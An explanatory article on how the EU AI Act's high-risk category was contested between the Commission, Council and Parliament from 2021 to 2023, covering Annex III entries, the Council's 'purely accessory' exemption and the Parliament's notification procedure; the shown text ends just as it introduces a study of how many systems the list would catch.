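# The dispute over high-risk classification in the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023

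## What did "high-risk" mean in the Commission's 2021 proposal, and why did the label matter?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It regulates the sale and use of AI systems across the EU, and how strict its rules are depends mainly on what a system is for. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021, and national governments and members of the European Parliament negotiated over it until December 2023. Much of their argument was about which uses of AI should be labelled "high-risk", and whether a company whose product had one of those uses could decide for itself that the label did not apply.

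### The tiers and the duties

The Commission sorted uses of AI by the risk they posed. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the note that introduces the legal text, lists three grades of risk, which are unacceptable, high, and low or minimal. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), its web page on the plan, lists four because it treats "limited risk" as a separate level. The proposal banned a short list of unacceptable-risk practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies could sell high-risk systems that met certain conditions. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, carried only a duty to tell people what they were dealing with. The proposal imposed no obligations on the remaining systems. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an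 official summary, places the "vast majority" of AI systems in this last group and gives spam filters and AI-enabled video games as examples.

The step up into the high-risk class was steep. The duties fell mostly on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. Below the high-risk line, a provider could sign up to a voluntary code of conduct or do nothing beyond any disclosure duty. Above it, the provider had a good deal to do before the first sale:

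- run a risk management process covering the system's whole life;
- train the system on data that was "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete";
- write technical documentation and instructions for use;
- build in automatic logs, and the means for a person to oversee the system and stop it;
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity;
- keep a quality management system, which means written procedures for design, testing, data handling and staff responsibilities;
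- carry out a conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the legal requirements), sign a declaration to that effect and affix the CE mark familiar from toys and electrical goods.

Providers of systems on the Commission's list of high-risk uses also had to enter them in a public EU database. After the sale, they had to monitor the system, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw it if it broke the rules. The organisation using the system (the "user" in the 2021 text, the "deployer" in the final Act) had lighter duties. It had to follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance and keep any logs it controlled.

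For most listed high-risk uses, the provider did the conformity assessment itself, without waiting for outside approval. Madiega (2023) explains in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for the Parliament, that only systems for biometric identification needed a notified body, an independent organisation that tests products. The European Commission defended this by arguing that regulation was at an early stage, the sector was very innovative and expertise in auditing AI was still scarce. For most providers, the label meant engineering work, paperwork and exposure to later inspection.

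### Two routes into the class

Article 6 of the proposal set out two routes to high-risk classification. The first, in Article 6(1), covered AI in products already regulated by EU safety law, and an AI system had to meet two conditions. It had to be a safety component of a product, or itself a product, covered by one of the laws listed in Annex II, which deal with machinery, toys, lifts, medical devices and other goods. Those laws also had to require a third party to check the product before sale. AI that steers a surgical robot would normally meet both conditions, but AI in a machine that its maker may certify without a third party would fail the second. Cars and aircraft have their own approval regimes, so the Commission planned to bring the AI requirements into later rules under those regimes instead of applying them directly.

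The second route caused most of the dispute. Article 6(2) stated that "AI systems referred to in Annex III shall also be considered high-risk." Annex III listed uses in eight areas, and any system with a listed use was high-risk. The article had no threshold of harm, no exception for tools that play a small part in a decision, and no procedure for arguing that a particular product was safe.

A system's intended purpose, the use for which the provider offered it, decided whether it was high-risk. The European Commission took this idea from product safety law and explained that classification depended on the purpose and manner of use as well as on the function performed. The same ranking software could therefore be free of duties when a shop sold it for sorting customer complaints and high-risk when a recruitment firm sold it for sorting job applicants. A provider had to read the entries and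 judge whether its product matched one, but it was neither required nor entitled to judge whether a matching product was dangerous.

| Area in Annex III (2021) | One of the listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | Identifying people at a distance, live or from recordings |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the running of road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
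| Education and vocational training | Assessing students |
| Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment | Screening or filtering job applications |
| Essential private and public services and benefits | Evaluating a person's creditworthiness |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Checking whether travel documents are genuine |
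| Administration of justice and democratic processes | Helping a court to research and interpret facts and law |

The eight areas contained 21 entries, 11 of which concerned the police or border authorities. The entries varied widely in breadth. Some covered a decision with obvious stakes, such as revoking a person's welfare benefits. Others included supporting work, such as advertising vacancies, allocating tasks among employees, or looking up the law for a judge. Only one entry had its own exception, for small-scale providers that built a credit-scoring system and used it themselves.

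### How the list could change

The Commission wanted to be able to cover worrying new uses of AI without a new law each time, so Article 7 let it add them to Annex III by delegated act, a measure it adopts alone under powers lent by the legislators. A new use had to fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least as severe and probable as the risk from uses already on the list. The article set out eight criteria for comparing the risks, including how widely people used the system, what harm it had already done, whether the people affected could opt out of the result, whether they were in a weak position relative to the organisation using it, and how easily anyone could reverse the outcome. The Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, could block an addition within three months, or six if either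 asked for more time, and either could withdraw the power.

Article 7 allowed the Commission to add uses within the eight existing areas, but not to remove a use that had turned out to be harmless or to add a ninth area. Either of those changes required an amending law and the full legislative procedure. The Commission also had to assess every year whether the list needed amendment, but this duty gave it no wider power to change the list. An entry that was too broad in the original text would therefore be hard to correct later, which gave everyone a reason to fight over the wording at the start.

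Article 7 also came closer than any other part of the proposal to assessing actual risk. Its criteria included harm, dependence and reversibility, much as a case-by-case test would. But the Commission was to apply them when deciding whether to list a type of use, with no one applying them to an individual company's product.

### How many systems the Commission expected to catch

The Commission estimated that the requirements would apply to no more than 5% to 15% of all AI applications. This figure was largely an assumption, based on the reasoning that high-risk uses were exceptional by design. The Commission admitted that it could not calculate the costs precisely until legislators settled the list of high-risk uses.

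The estimate mattered because the projected cost of compliance depended on it. The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that the high-risk requirements would add about €6,000 to €7,000, excluding work a careful company would do anyway. If every AI system in the EU had to comply, the total for 2025 would be at most about €3 billion. If only 5% to 15% had to, it would be between €100 million and €500 million. On these figures, each additional ten percentage points of systems classified as high-risk would add about €300 million. Outside checks, where the law required them, would cost around €100 million more. The totals exclude human oversight, which might cost organisations using the systems another €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

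Critics disputed both the cost per system and the share of systems that would be high-risk. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a technology trade association, expected high compliance costs and heavy paperwork, especially for small companies and start-ups. *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), from ITIF, a Washington think tank, describes the dispute over cost per system. Ben Mueller, an analyst who had published a study of the Act's costs for the Center for Data Innovation, counted the cost of a quality management system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff replied that including it would be "misleading" because most companies making AI already had one. Mueller said the debate "rests on what fraction of AI systems will be deemed high risk".

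In March 2022 Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament who followed the bill for the centre-right European People's Party, took up that point. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022), he asked the coordinators of the two parliamentary committees handling the bill to have the Parliament's own impact assessment unit carry out a substitute assessment. He cited the Commission's figure as 10% and contrasted it with what he called an "expansive definition" of high-risk systems. His doubt was reasonable, since nobody had counted the systems that matched the 21 entries, but the lack of a count also weakens any confident claim that the true share was much higher. The range of 5% to 15% is best read as the Commission's statement of how narrow it meant the class to be.

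### Who makes the law, and when

The AI Act went through the ordinary legislative procedure, the EU's usual way of making law. The Commission writes the proposal, the directly elected Parliament and the Council each draw up amendments, and the law passes only if both approve the same text. The Council's presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the state holding it drafts the compromises. Slovenia, France, Czechia, Sweden and Spain did so in turn. In the Parliament, the internal market and civil liberties committees shared the work, led by Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. Once both institutions have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in trilogues to settle a common text.

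The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note from the Spanish presidency to the member states' ambassadors, sets out most of the sequence:

- 21 April 2021: the Commission adopts its proposal.
- 6 December 2022: the Council unanimously adopts its general approach, the position it takes into negotiations.
- 14 June 2023: the Parliament votes on its position, and the first trilogue follows on the same day.
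- 18 July 2023: the second trilogue settles some of the less controversial parts.
- 2 and 3 October 2023: the third trilogue takes up the classification rules and Annex III.
- December 2023: after a fourth trilogue, the fifth ends in a political deal.

Some article and annex numbers changed between the proposal and the final Act. The list of product safety laws moved from Annex II to Annex I, and the duty to register systems moved from Article 51 to Article 49. Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III kept their numbers.

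### A fixed list or a case-by-case test

The Commission's 2021 proposal assessed risk once for each category of use. This makes the law predictable, because a company can check its plans against the list before writing any code, and a customer or inspector reading the same entry should usually reach the same answer. But it also puts very different tools under the same rules. A program that rejects job applicants on its own clearly filters applications, but on a literal reading, a program that only sets aside incomplete forms for a recruiter to review also does. Under the 2021 text, both would be subject to every high-risk duty. The proposal's broad definition of AI made it more likely that such different tools would be treated alike. DIGITALEUROPE objected that the definition covered logic-based and statistical software, including applications that raise no major concern about safety or opaqueness.

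A test applied to each system could tell the two recruitment programs apart, but someone has to apply it. A public authority has no stake in the result, but the European Commission expected each member state to need only between 1 and 25 full-time staff to supervise the regulation, hardly enough to rule on every product before sale. The provider knows its system best and can decide at once, but it saves money by deciding that the system is not high-risk. An inspector can overturn a wrong decision, though perhaps only after the system has been sorting real applicants for some time. The Council and the Parliament each added a test to Article 6, and both left the first decision to the provider.

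## Which uses of AI did each institution want on the high-risk list?

The Council wanted a slightly shorter list than the Commission had proposed, and the Parliament wanted a longer one. The Commission's Annex III had 21 entries, the Council's version of December 2022 had 19, and the Parliament's of June 2023 had 27. The adopted list has 25. These totals don't reflect some of the sharpest disagreements. The Council deleted crime analytics, which freed the providers of those systems from the high-risk duties, while the Parliament deleted predictive policing in order to ban it.

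In a Council of the European Union note dated 25 September 2023, the Spanish presidency put the three versions side by side, with a fourth column for wording that the negotiators had provisionally agreed. The table below compares ten contested uses in that note with the adopted *Annex III*.

| Use | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Adopted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and health insurance | Not listed | Listed, except small firms' own systems | Listed | Listed |
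| Credit scoring | Listed, except small providers' own systems | Listed, except small firms' own systems | Listed, except fraud detection | Listed, except fraud detection |
| Predicting that a person will offend | Listed | Listed | Banned | Listed; banned if based solely on profiling |
| Crime analytics | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Checking travel documents | Listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
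| Identifying people in border surveillance | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed, in narrower terms |
| Forecasting migration | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |
| Emotion recognition | Listed for police and border use | Listed for police and border use | Listed where not banned | Listed where not banned |
| Influencing voters | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Listed |
| Recommender systems of very large social media platforms | Not listed | Not listed | Listed | Not listed |

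### The early drafts

The Slovenian presidency wrote the first partial compromise, which the Council of the European Union (2021) scheduled for discussion on 30 November 2021. The compromise added insurance to the high-risk list. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal*, the compromise also widened the infrastructure area to include environmental protection.

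The Czech presidency's draft of July 2022 instead removed from the list environmental protection, pollution control, deepfake detection and biometric categorisation (sorting people into groups by their physical or behavioural features), according to Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk*. France wanted deeper cuts to the infrastructure entries. The outlet also reported a suggestion that the Council could later trade items such as biometric categorisation for concessions from the Parliament. By December, the member states had agreed to delete deepfake detection by police, crime analytics and checks on travel documents, and to add critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance (Council of the European Union, 2022).

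In the Parliament, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache's draft report of spring 2022 added systems that political parties or politicians use to influence votes, systems intended for children, and systems able to write news or scientific articles, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*. In the committee debate, Axel Voss of the European People's Party wanted the law to concentrate on autonomous systems and not hold back development. Deirdre Clune, from the same party, relayed complaints from industry and academics that some definitions were hard to interpret. Only the addition on voting was still on the list when the Parliament adopted its position in June 2023.

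### Insurance and credit

The Commission had listed credit scoring but not insurance. The Slovenian draft added insurance because of the potential for "financial exclusion and discrimination", as quoted by Sidley. The Czech draft of July 2022 then dropped an entry on setting premiums, underwriting and assessing claims. In its written comments on the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the Italian delegation said it "strongly opposes" the removal. It argued that leaving insurers out could harm consumers and would subject banks and insurers in the same financial market to different rules.

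The second argument was stronger, since a lender's scoring model and an insurer's pricing model do much the same thing with personal data. But Italy's remedy was very broad. Italy proposed to list all AI "intended to be used in the insurance sector" and have the Commission work out the specific uses with EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor. EIOPA had already written to the legislators to propose identifying the risky uses in more detail. Until the Commission had specified the uses, a provider could not have known whether a tool for routing customers' emails was covered.

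PYMNTS (2022), a payments news site, called insurance "a heated topic" in the Council, and the Czech presidency was still adjusting its text in November. The governments eventually listed risk assessment and pricing for individuals, but only in life and health insurance. The Parliament's version covered the same two kinds of insurance but referred to eligibility decisions. The adopted entry uses the Council's wording, so it excludes motor insurance, home insurance and claims handling.

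The institutions also disagreed about exceptions for small firms. The Council kept the Commission's exception for small providers' own credit-scoring systems, specified that it covered micro and small enterprises, and added the same exception for insurers. The Parliament included neither exception. A progress report from the Council of the European Union shows that ministers had worried since 2021 about the burden on small companies.

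The Spanish presidency proposed to give up both in September 2023. It called this a compromise and added that the effect of a harmful system on fundamental rights in these two cases "would not depend on the size of the company". That is plainly right for the individual applicant, because a refusal from a small lender's faulty model harms them as much as one from a large bank's. Size does affect how many people a faulty model reaches, and the Commission's own criteria for adding uses to the list include how widely a system is used. But that is a reason for lighter duties for small firms rather than an exception, and the negotiators lightened those duties elsewhere. By November they had agreed to let the smallest companies meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way, according to a later note from the Council of the European Union. The adopted list has no exception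 for small firms.

The final high-risk list includes the Parliament's exception for AI that detects financial fraud. Without it, a bank's tool for spotting stolen identities might have counted as part of a credit assessment. But a false fraud alert can shut a person out of a loan as effectively as a low credit score. Members of the Parliament knew the danger of such errors. Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that they widened their ban on predictive policing because of the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which a flawed algorithm led to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. The exception applies only to the entry on credit, so a welfare agency's system for revoking or reclaiming benefits remains high-risk under a different entry.

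### Policing

Seven of the Commission's 21 entries concerned the police. The Council and Parliament agreed to delete one of them, the detection of deepfakes. A deepfake detector examines a recording and does not judge a person's character or future conduct. The deletion had a limited effect because all three versions included an entry on evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. As worded, that entry still covers a deepfake detector when investigators use it to decide whether a video is genuine.

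The institutions disagreed about crime analytics, which the Commission had listed and described as searching large data sets to find unknown patterns or hidden relationships. The Parliament wanted to keep the entry and extend it to EU agencies that support the police. The Council deleted it, and the adopted list leaves it out. One argument for the deletion is that a pattern is only a lead, which an officer still has to investigate. But the pattern may be the only reason a person comes under suspicion, and that person may never learn of it. The adopted list keeps a separate entry on police profiling, so analytics that evaluate individuals are probably still covered, while tools that look for links between events or transactions are not.

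Predictive policing was the hardest of the police issues. The Commission's list had two entries on it, one for assessing a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim and one for predicting crimes from profiles or personality traits. The Council kept both. Tudorache had called for a ban in 2022, and by April 2023 the Parliament's groups had agreed on one that also covered administrative offences. High-risk classification lets the police use a system once its provider has met the requirements, while a ban rests on the view that treating people as suspects because of their profile is unacceptable however much the system is tested.

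In November 2023 the Spanish presidency offered to ban the prediction of individual offending "in a limited and targeted way". The adopted Act bans assessments of the risk of offending that rest on profiling alone, and Annex III lists as high-risk the systems that assess this risk "not solely on the basis of the profiling" of a person. A system that combines a profile with other evidence is therefore high-risk, and the boundary depends on how much the other evidence contributes. Annex III has a separate entry for systems that assess who may become a victim of crime.

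### Migration and borders

The Commission listed AI for checking travel documents as high-risk, and the Parliament agreed. The Council removed it, and the adopted text expressly excludes such checks from a new entry on identifying people. The Czech draft of July 2022 made a related exclusion for systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, on the grounds that their effect on fundamental rights was likely to be minor compared with that of identification systems that may process the data of large numbers of people. The same reasoning fits a passport scanner, although a false alarm might have more than a minor effect on the traveller who is stopped.

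The Parliament proposed two new migration entries. The first covered systems that monitor, surveil or process data at borders in order to detect, recognise or identify people. The adopted entry still covers detecting, recognising and identifying people, but omits the words about surveillance and data processing. The second proposed entry, which was not adopted, covered forecasts of migration movements and border crossings. A forecast fits awkwardly in a list based on effects on individuals because it concerns numbers of people and does not decide anyone's asylum claim. It can still affect individuals, for instance if a government uses it to decide which route to close.

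The Parliament also succeeded in extending most of the police and migration entries to EU bodies such as Europol and Frontex. It had accepted lie detectors on the list only "insofar as their use is permitted" by EU and national law, and the adopted text applies a similar condition to all uses in the biometrics, policing and migration areas. A police force therefore cannot cite Annex III as its legal basis for using a system.

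### Biometrics and emotion recognition

The Commission's heading for the first area mentioned both biometric identification and categorisation, but its only entry covered remote identification, live or from recordings. The Council kept remote identification and dropped categorisation from the heading. The Parliament wanted to ban much more, including emotion recognition by police and border authorities, at work and in education. It wanted to list any biometric inference that remained legal as high-risk. Biometric Update reports that in 2022 many people called for a ban on live facial recognition, while experts warned of the compliance burden on developers.

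Some uses that the Parliament wanted to ban, but the governments did not, were then classified as high-risk instead. On 24 November 2023 the Spanish presidency told the ambassadors that member states had very little flexibility on prohibitions. It proposed to accept a few of the Parliament's bans, including those on emotion recognition at work and in education, and "in the spirit of compromise" to classify the uses covered by the rejected bans as high-risk. This returned biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics to the list, 16 months after the Czech draft had removed it. The Commission's version had listed emotion recognition only when police or migration authorities used it. The adopted list has a general entry for emotion recognition, which also covers private companies, such as a shop that reads its customers' faces.

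### Elections and social media

The election entry met fairly little resistance. The Parliament's text covered AI intended to influence the outcome of a vote or how people vote, and excluded tools whose output voters never see, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. The exclusion addressed the obvious objection that the entry would make every party database high-risk. The Council's text had no such entry, but negotiators had provisionally agreed to the Parliament's wording by September 2023, and the adopted list includes it almost unchanged.

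The Parliament wanted some recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos that a user sees, on the high-risk list. Euractiv reports that centre-left members obtained this entry in the last round of bargaining before the Parliament's deal of 27 April 2023. The text adopted in June covered these systems only on social media platforms that the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services, classes as very large, and only when they recommend content made by users. It did not cover an online shop's product suggestions.

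Supporters could point to the reach of these recommender systems, which shape what many millions of people read. The main difficulty was duplication, since the Digital Services Act already requires the same platforms to assess and reduce the risks their recommender systems create. The September table still marked the entry as open. The final text, which the Parliament approved on 13 March 2024 and the Council of the European Union published, left it out.

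### Schools, workplaces and public services

Some less disputed changes affect more organisations. The Parliament added systems that decide what level of education a person should receive and systems that monitor tests for cheating, and the adopted list includes both. The Parliament and the Council both narrowed the Commission's wording on employment. "Advertising vacancies" became placing targeted job advertisements, and allocating tasks now counts as high-risk only if it depends on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A program that gives the next delivery to the nearest free driver would probably not be covered.

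The Parliament wanted the public services entry to name healthcare, housing, electricity, heating and internet access, but got only healthcare. It succeeded in getting systems that sort emergency calls and emergency patients listed. It did not get rail and air traffic added to the infrastructure entries, or administrative bodies treated like courts, although the list now includes systems used in a similar way in out-of-court dispute resolution.

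### What waited for December

By 25 September 2023, the negotiators' staff had provisional wording for education, employment, public benefits, emergency services, elections, asylum applications and police profiling. They also had provisional wording for credit, insurance and the courts, subject to final checks by the Parliament. Eleven entries remained open, and all of them concerned biometrics, the police or borders, except for recommender systems.

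The political negotiators failed to agree on the list on 2 and 3 October. They planned to return to it on 24 October without the biometric and law enforcement uses, which the Council of the European Union postponed so that the two sides could discuss them together with the bans. The November note reports a deal on 24 October about how to classify systems, but does not mention one on the list. However, the only entries from the list that it still includes among the topics for the last trilogue are the biometric ones tied to the bans. The rest of the list was most likely no longer in dispute by then, while negotiators left biometrics and predictive policing for the final bargain in December.

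### The power to change the list later

The 2021 proposal let the Commission add uses to Annex III but not remove them. The Parliament and the Council both wanted it to be able to remove them too. The Parliament also deleted the condition that a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas. It wanted the Commission to consult affected groups, industry, unions and civil society before any change, and to give public reasons when an authority or the Parliament asked it to reconsider a classification. The Council kept the eight areas and proposed a review every two years instead of every year.

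The adopted Article 7 is closer to the Council's model. It keeps the 2021 conditions for adding a use. Cabral explains in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* that these conditions also apply to modifying one. The Commission may also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as this does not lower the overall level of protection. The yearly review stayed. Adding a ninth area still requires a new law. Cabral argues that this route may be too slow and that a general test of risk would have served individuals and businesses better.

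Crime analytics and migration forecasting were dropped in 2023, but both belong to existing areas, so the Commission could list them without a new law if it found the risk high enough. The limit to existing areas matters more for uses nobody has thought of yet, which may fall outside them.

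## Why did the Council and the Parliament let providers exempt listed systems?

Some harmless tools matched the same list entry as dangerous ones, and rewording the list could not fully separate them. The Council began work on an exemption in the summer of 2022, and the Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023. Both versions let the provider decide first whether its system was exempt. They differed on what the provider had to show and whether it had to tell anyone.

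### The Czech options paper

Two weeks before Czechia took over the Council presidency, it raised the idea in the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The paper, dated 17 June, was written for a meeting of national officials on 5 July and draws on comments that governments had already made. Some governments feared that the "broad terms of Annex III" would catch systems unlikely to cause serious violations of fundamental rights or other significant risks. There were also calls to list only clearly defined uses, backed by an impact assessment.

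The presidency offered governments a choice of three approaches to Article 6:

- Leave the article alone, and ease the burden on providers by sharpening or deleting entries in the list.
- Add general criteria for significant risk. Each provider would assess its own system against them, and the Commission might later spell the criteria out.
- Look at what the system produces. A system that takes the decision itself would always be high-risk. One that gives information to a human decision-maker would be high-risk only if that information mattered enough to create a significant risk.

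According to the paper, the last approach would probably be easier for providers than general criteria. It suggested using guidance on medical software as a starting point for judging how significant a system's information is.

The Council made the entries on the high-risk list more precise and added an exemption that depended on a system's output. The Parliament's later version looks more like self-assessment against general criteria.

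### The "purely accessory" test

The presidency's next draft, in July 2022, introduced the phrase "purely accessory", which the Council kept. According to Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s powers*, classification would take into account how immediate the output's effect was and whether the output was purely accessory to the human's action or decision. The Commission would define the phrase more precisely in implementing acts, which are detailed binding rules made under a law.

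The Council of the European Union's text of 25 November, which ministers adopted as the general approach on 6 December, no longer mentioned immediacy. Under it, a listed system was high-risk unless its output was purely accessory to the action or decision and "not therefore likely to lead to a significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, output with "only negligible or minor relevance" to a human decision could count as purely accessory, such as translation for information or the management of documents. Under the same recital, profiling should not typically count as accessory.

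Under these examples, a program that translates a foreign applicant's covering letter for a recruiter would normally be exempt, while one that scores applicants on their personality would still be high-risk. A program that sets aside incomplete application forms is harder to classify because it both manages documents and filters candidates.

The Commission had to settle such cases in implementing acts within a year of the Act's entry into force, and representatives of the member states would vote on its drafts. In October the presidency had reworded this task to make its purpose clearer, according to the Council's note to its fourth draft. The ministers thus agreed on a phrase but left much of its meaning to be decided later. Article 6 did not require a provider relying on the exemption to notify an authority or record its reasons.

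### Estonia's objections

Estonia sent the most detailed criticism from inside the Council in its comments of 4 October 2022 (Council of the EU, *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*). It agreed that Annex III needed limits but pointed out that the annex already had some. For instance, the entry on admission to schools and universities would not cover a tool that corrects the grammar of an acceptance letter.

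Estonia's first objection concerned decision-support systems, which suggest a decision or supply some of the inputs for one. It said keeping them within the law was "absolutely crucial", because evidence suggested that they accounted for some of the worst cases so far for fundamental rights. An official's approval does little to protect the person affected if the official has simply followed the system's suggestion. The November recital on profiling met part of this concern, but it did not address systems that influence a decision without profiling anyone, such as one that summarises the evidence in a case file.

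Estonia also argued that a provider could not reliably apply the test. Whether an output is accessory depends on the design of the system and on how each customer uses it, which the provider may not know during development. Suppose two employers buy the same program for ranking applicants. One has a recruiter read every application, and the other opens only the top ten. The program matters far more in the second firm. The 2021 proposal already required providers to state an intended purpose, but stating what a product is for is much easier than predicting how much customers will rely on it.

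Estonia expected this gap to tempt providers to state in their contracts that customers may use the system only in an accessory way. The provider would then seem to escape its obligations, even if customers relied on the output.

The remaining objections were about enforcement. Even with guidance from the Commission, providers might have to make a subjective judgement, and Estonia thought this would "almost certainly" lead to different interpretations, weaker compliance and harder supervision. It cited four years of experience with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose unclear scope had undermined enforcement. Supervisors would find it especially hard to judge what was accessory when the AI was one part of a complex system.

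Estonia instead proposed an explicit list of exempt uses, perhaps in a separate annex. The Commission could update the list, and the member states would also have a procedure for changing it. A provider would then match its product to a description, as it already did with Annex III, rather than estimate how much the product influenced other people's decisions. But a list can be out of date or badly worded, as the disputes over Annex III had shown. The conditions agreed in late 2023 resemble Estonia's proposal, but this does not prove that the negotiators took them from it.

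If the Council kept the accessory test, Estonia wanted the wording to make clear that it was a limited exception. The September draft had classed listed systems as high-risk "if" their output was not purely accessory. The November text changed this to "unless" their output was purely accessory, which made high-risk the default and meant an exemption had to be justified. This was close to what Estonia had asked for. The ambassadors unanimously sent the text to ministers on 18 November, so Estonia accepted a compromise that still contained the phrase it had criticised.

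### Pressure from both sides

Civil society groups wanted no exemption. In a letter of 17 October 2022 to the Czech deputy prime minister, Ivan Bartoš, and the EU's digital ministers, they asked the Council to restore the Commission's original Article 6. They objected that providers would decide "in abstract" whether customers would use a system in an accessory way, and they warned of legal uncertainty and of loopholes for companies able to argue that their products did not fit the criteria. The letter was published in two versions. Fair Trials' *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022) has ten signatories, and AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections* also includes Amnesty Tech.

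Their argument overlaps with Estonia's, but their remedy, restoring the 2021 rule, is blunter. It would have removed the loophole and the uncertainty about what "accessory" means, but it would not have addressed the governments' original complaint about harmless systems.

The United States government wanted to go further than the Council. Its *U.S. Non-Paper regarding the September 2022 Revisions*, an informal diplomatic paper, called for a "more individualized risk-based assessment" of each system, covering the sources of threat, the system's vulnerabilities, and the likelihood and magnitude of effects. The US also wanted companies to be able to appeal if they believed the law had wrongly classed their products as high-risk. It welcomed the new wording of Article 6 and wanted the opening of Annex III to refer to the exemption, so that nobody would think listed systems were automatically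 high-risk.

Czech companies thought the accessory test would exempt too few systems. In the Confederation of Industry of the Czech Republic's *Open letter on the proposed regulation of artificial intelligence* (7 November 2022), the confederation's AI platform and its co-signatories argued that almost any influence on a human decision might still make a listed system high-risk. They wanted a system to count as high-risk only if its output "significantly determines what a person does or decides" and the system creates a material adverse risk to a person's rights, health or safety. They also urged the government to put quality before reaching a deal by the end of the year.

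The letter's weakest claim is that adequate human involvement and oversight are enough to avoid significant risk. The Council's own text required providers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider whose system avoided the high-risk class because a person was involved would also avoid the duty to make that person's oversight effective.

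BusinessEurope (2022), the main European employers' federation, was more pleased. In a statement of 30 November, it congratulated the Council on a compromise that avoided "blanket classification", though it still found the categories too wide. Its main complaint about the test was that investors would face uncertainty until the implementing act was adopted. It asked the Council to agree with the Parliament on an "unequivocal" way to identify high-risk uses. Estonia and the civil society groups had also complained about uncertainty, but for different reasons.

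### The Parliament's test and notification procedure

The Parliament's position, adopted on 14 June 2023, dropped the question of whether an output was accessory. Under its Article 6, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure, a significant risk to the environment also counted.

The text defined a significant risk by its severity, intensity, probability and duration taken together, and by its ability to affect an individual, a number of people or a particular group. An unlikely but very severe risk to one person could therefore qualify, as could a risk of mild harm to a whole group over many years.

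A provider that thought its listed system fell below this threshold had to go through a procedure:

1. It assessed the system, with the help of guidelines that the Commission had to publish.
2. Before putting the system on the market, it sent a reasoned notification to the national supervisory authority, the body that would enforce the Act in its country. If it intended the system for use in two or more member states, it wrote to the AI Office, a new EU body that the Parliament wanted to create. A one-page summary of the system's purpose and the reasons for the exemption could be enough.
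3. It could then sell the system immediately.
4. The authority had three months to object if it thought the provider had misclassified the system. It had to explain its objection, and the provider could contest it.
5. A provider that had misclassified its system and put it on the market before the three months ended faced a fine.

The fine gave providers a reason to wait if they were unsure that their system was exempt, though a confident provider could start selling at its own risk. Even after the three months had passed without an objection, the authority could act against a system that turned out to present a risk, as it could with any other AI system.

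| | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for exemption | Output is purely accessory and so unlikely to cause a significant risk | System poses no significant risk of harm |
| Who decides first | Provider | Provider |
| When an authority checks | During ordinary market inspections | Within three months of notification, and later if a risk appears |
| Who is told | Nobody | National authority or AI Office |
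| Who explains the test | Commission, in binding implementing acts | Commission, in guidelines |

The Parliament's procedure was the better safeguard, mainly because an authority would know which providers had claimed the exemption. Under the Council's text, it might learn of a claim only after a complaint or an inspection. But the Parliament's text required the authority to reply only if it disagreed, so silence could mean either that officials had accepted the provider's reasons or that a small national team had not had time to read them. Neither text required anyone to tell job applicants or benefit claimants that a system used on them was exempt.

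The Parliament's test also did not solve Estonia's problem of prediction. To judge severity, duration and the effect on groups, a provider needs to know even more about its customers than it does to judge whether an output is accessory. The authority could question the provider's answer, but it would be relying on the provider's own short description.

The Parliament's reasons for letting providers make the first decision on whether their systems were exempt are harder to trace than the Council's. One is probably that the draft law already relied on most providers to check their own compliance. The European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023), a committee text of 9 May, kept that rule. The length of the Parliament's list may also have mattered. It had 27 entries, so an automatic rule would have covered more systems than the Commission's had, and an exemption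 may have made the longer list acceptable to members worried about the burden on business.

### How many systems would the list catch?

The case for an exemption depended partly on how many harmless systems the list would catch, and legislators had little evidence about this. The fullest study of ordinary business software was *AI Act* (March 2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. It classified 106 systems from a public library, covering ten business functions such as purchasing, marketing and human resources.

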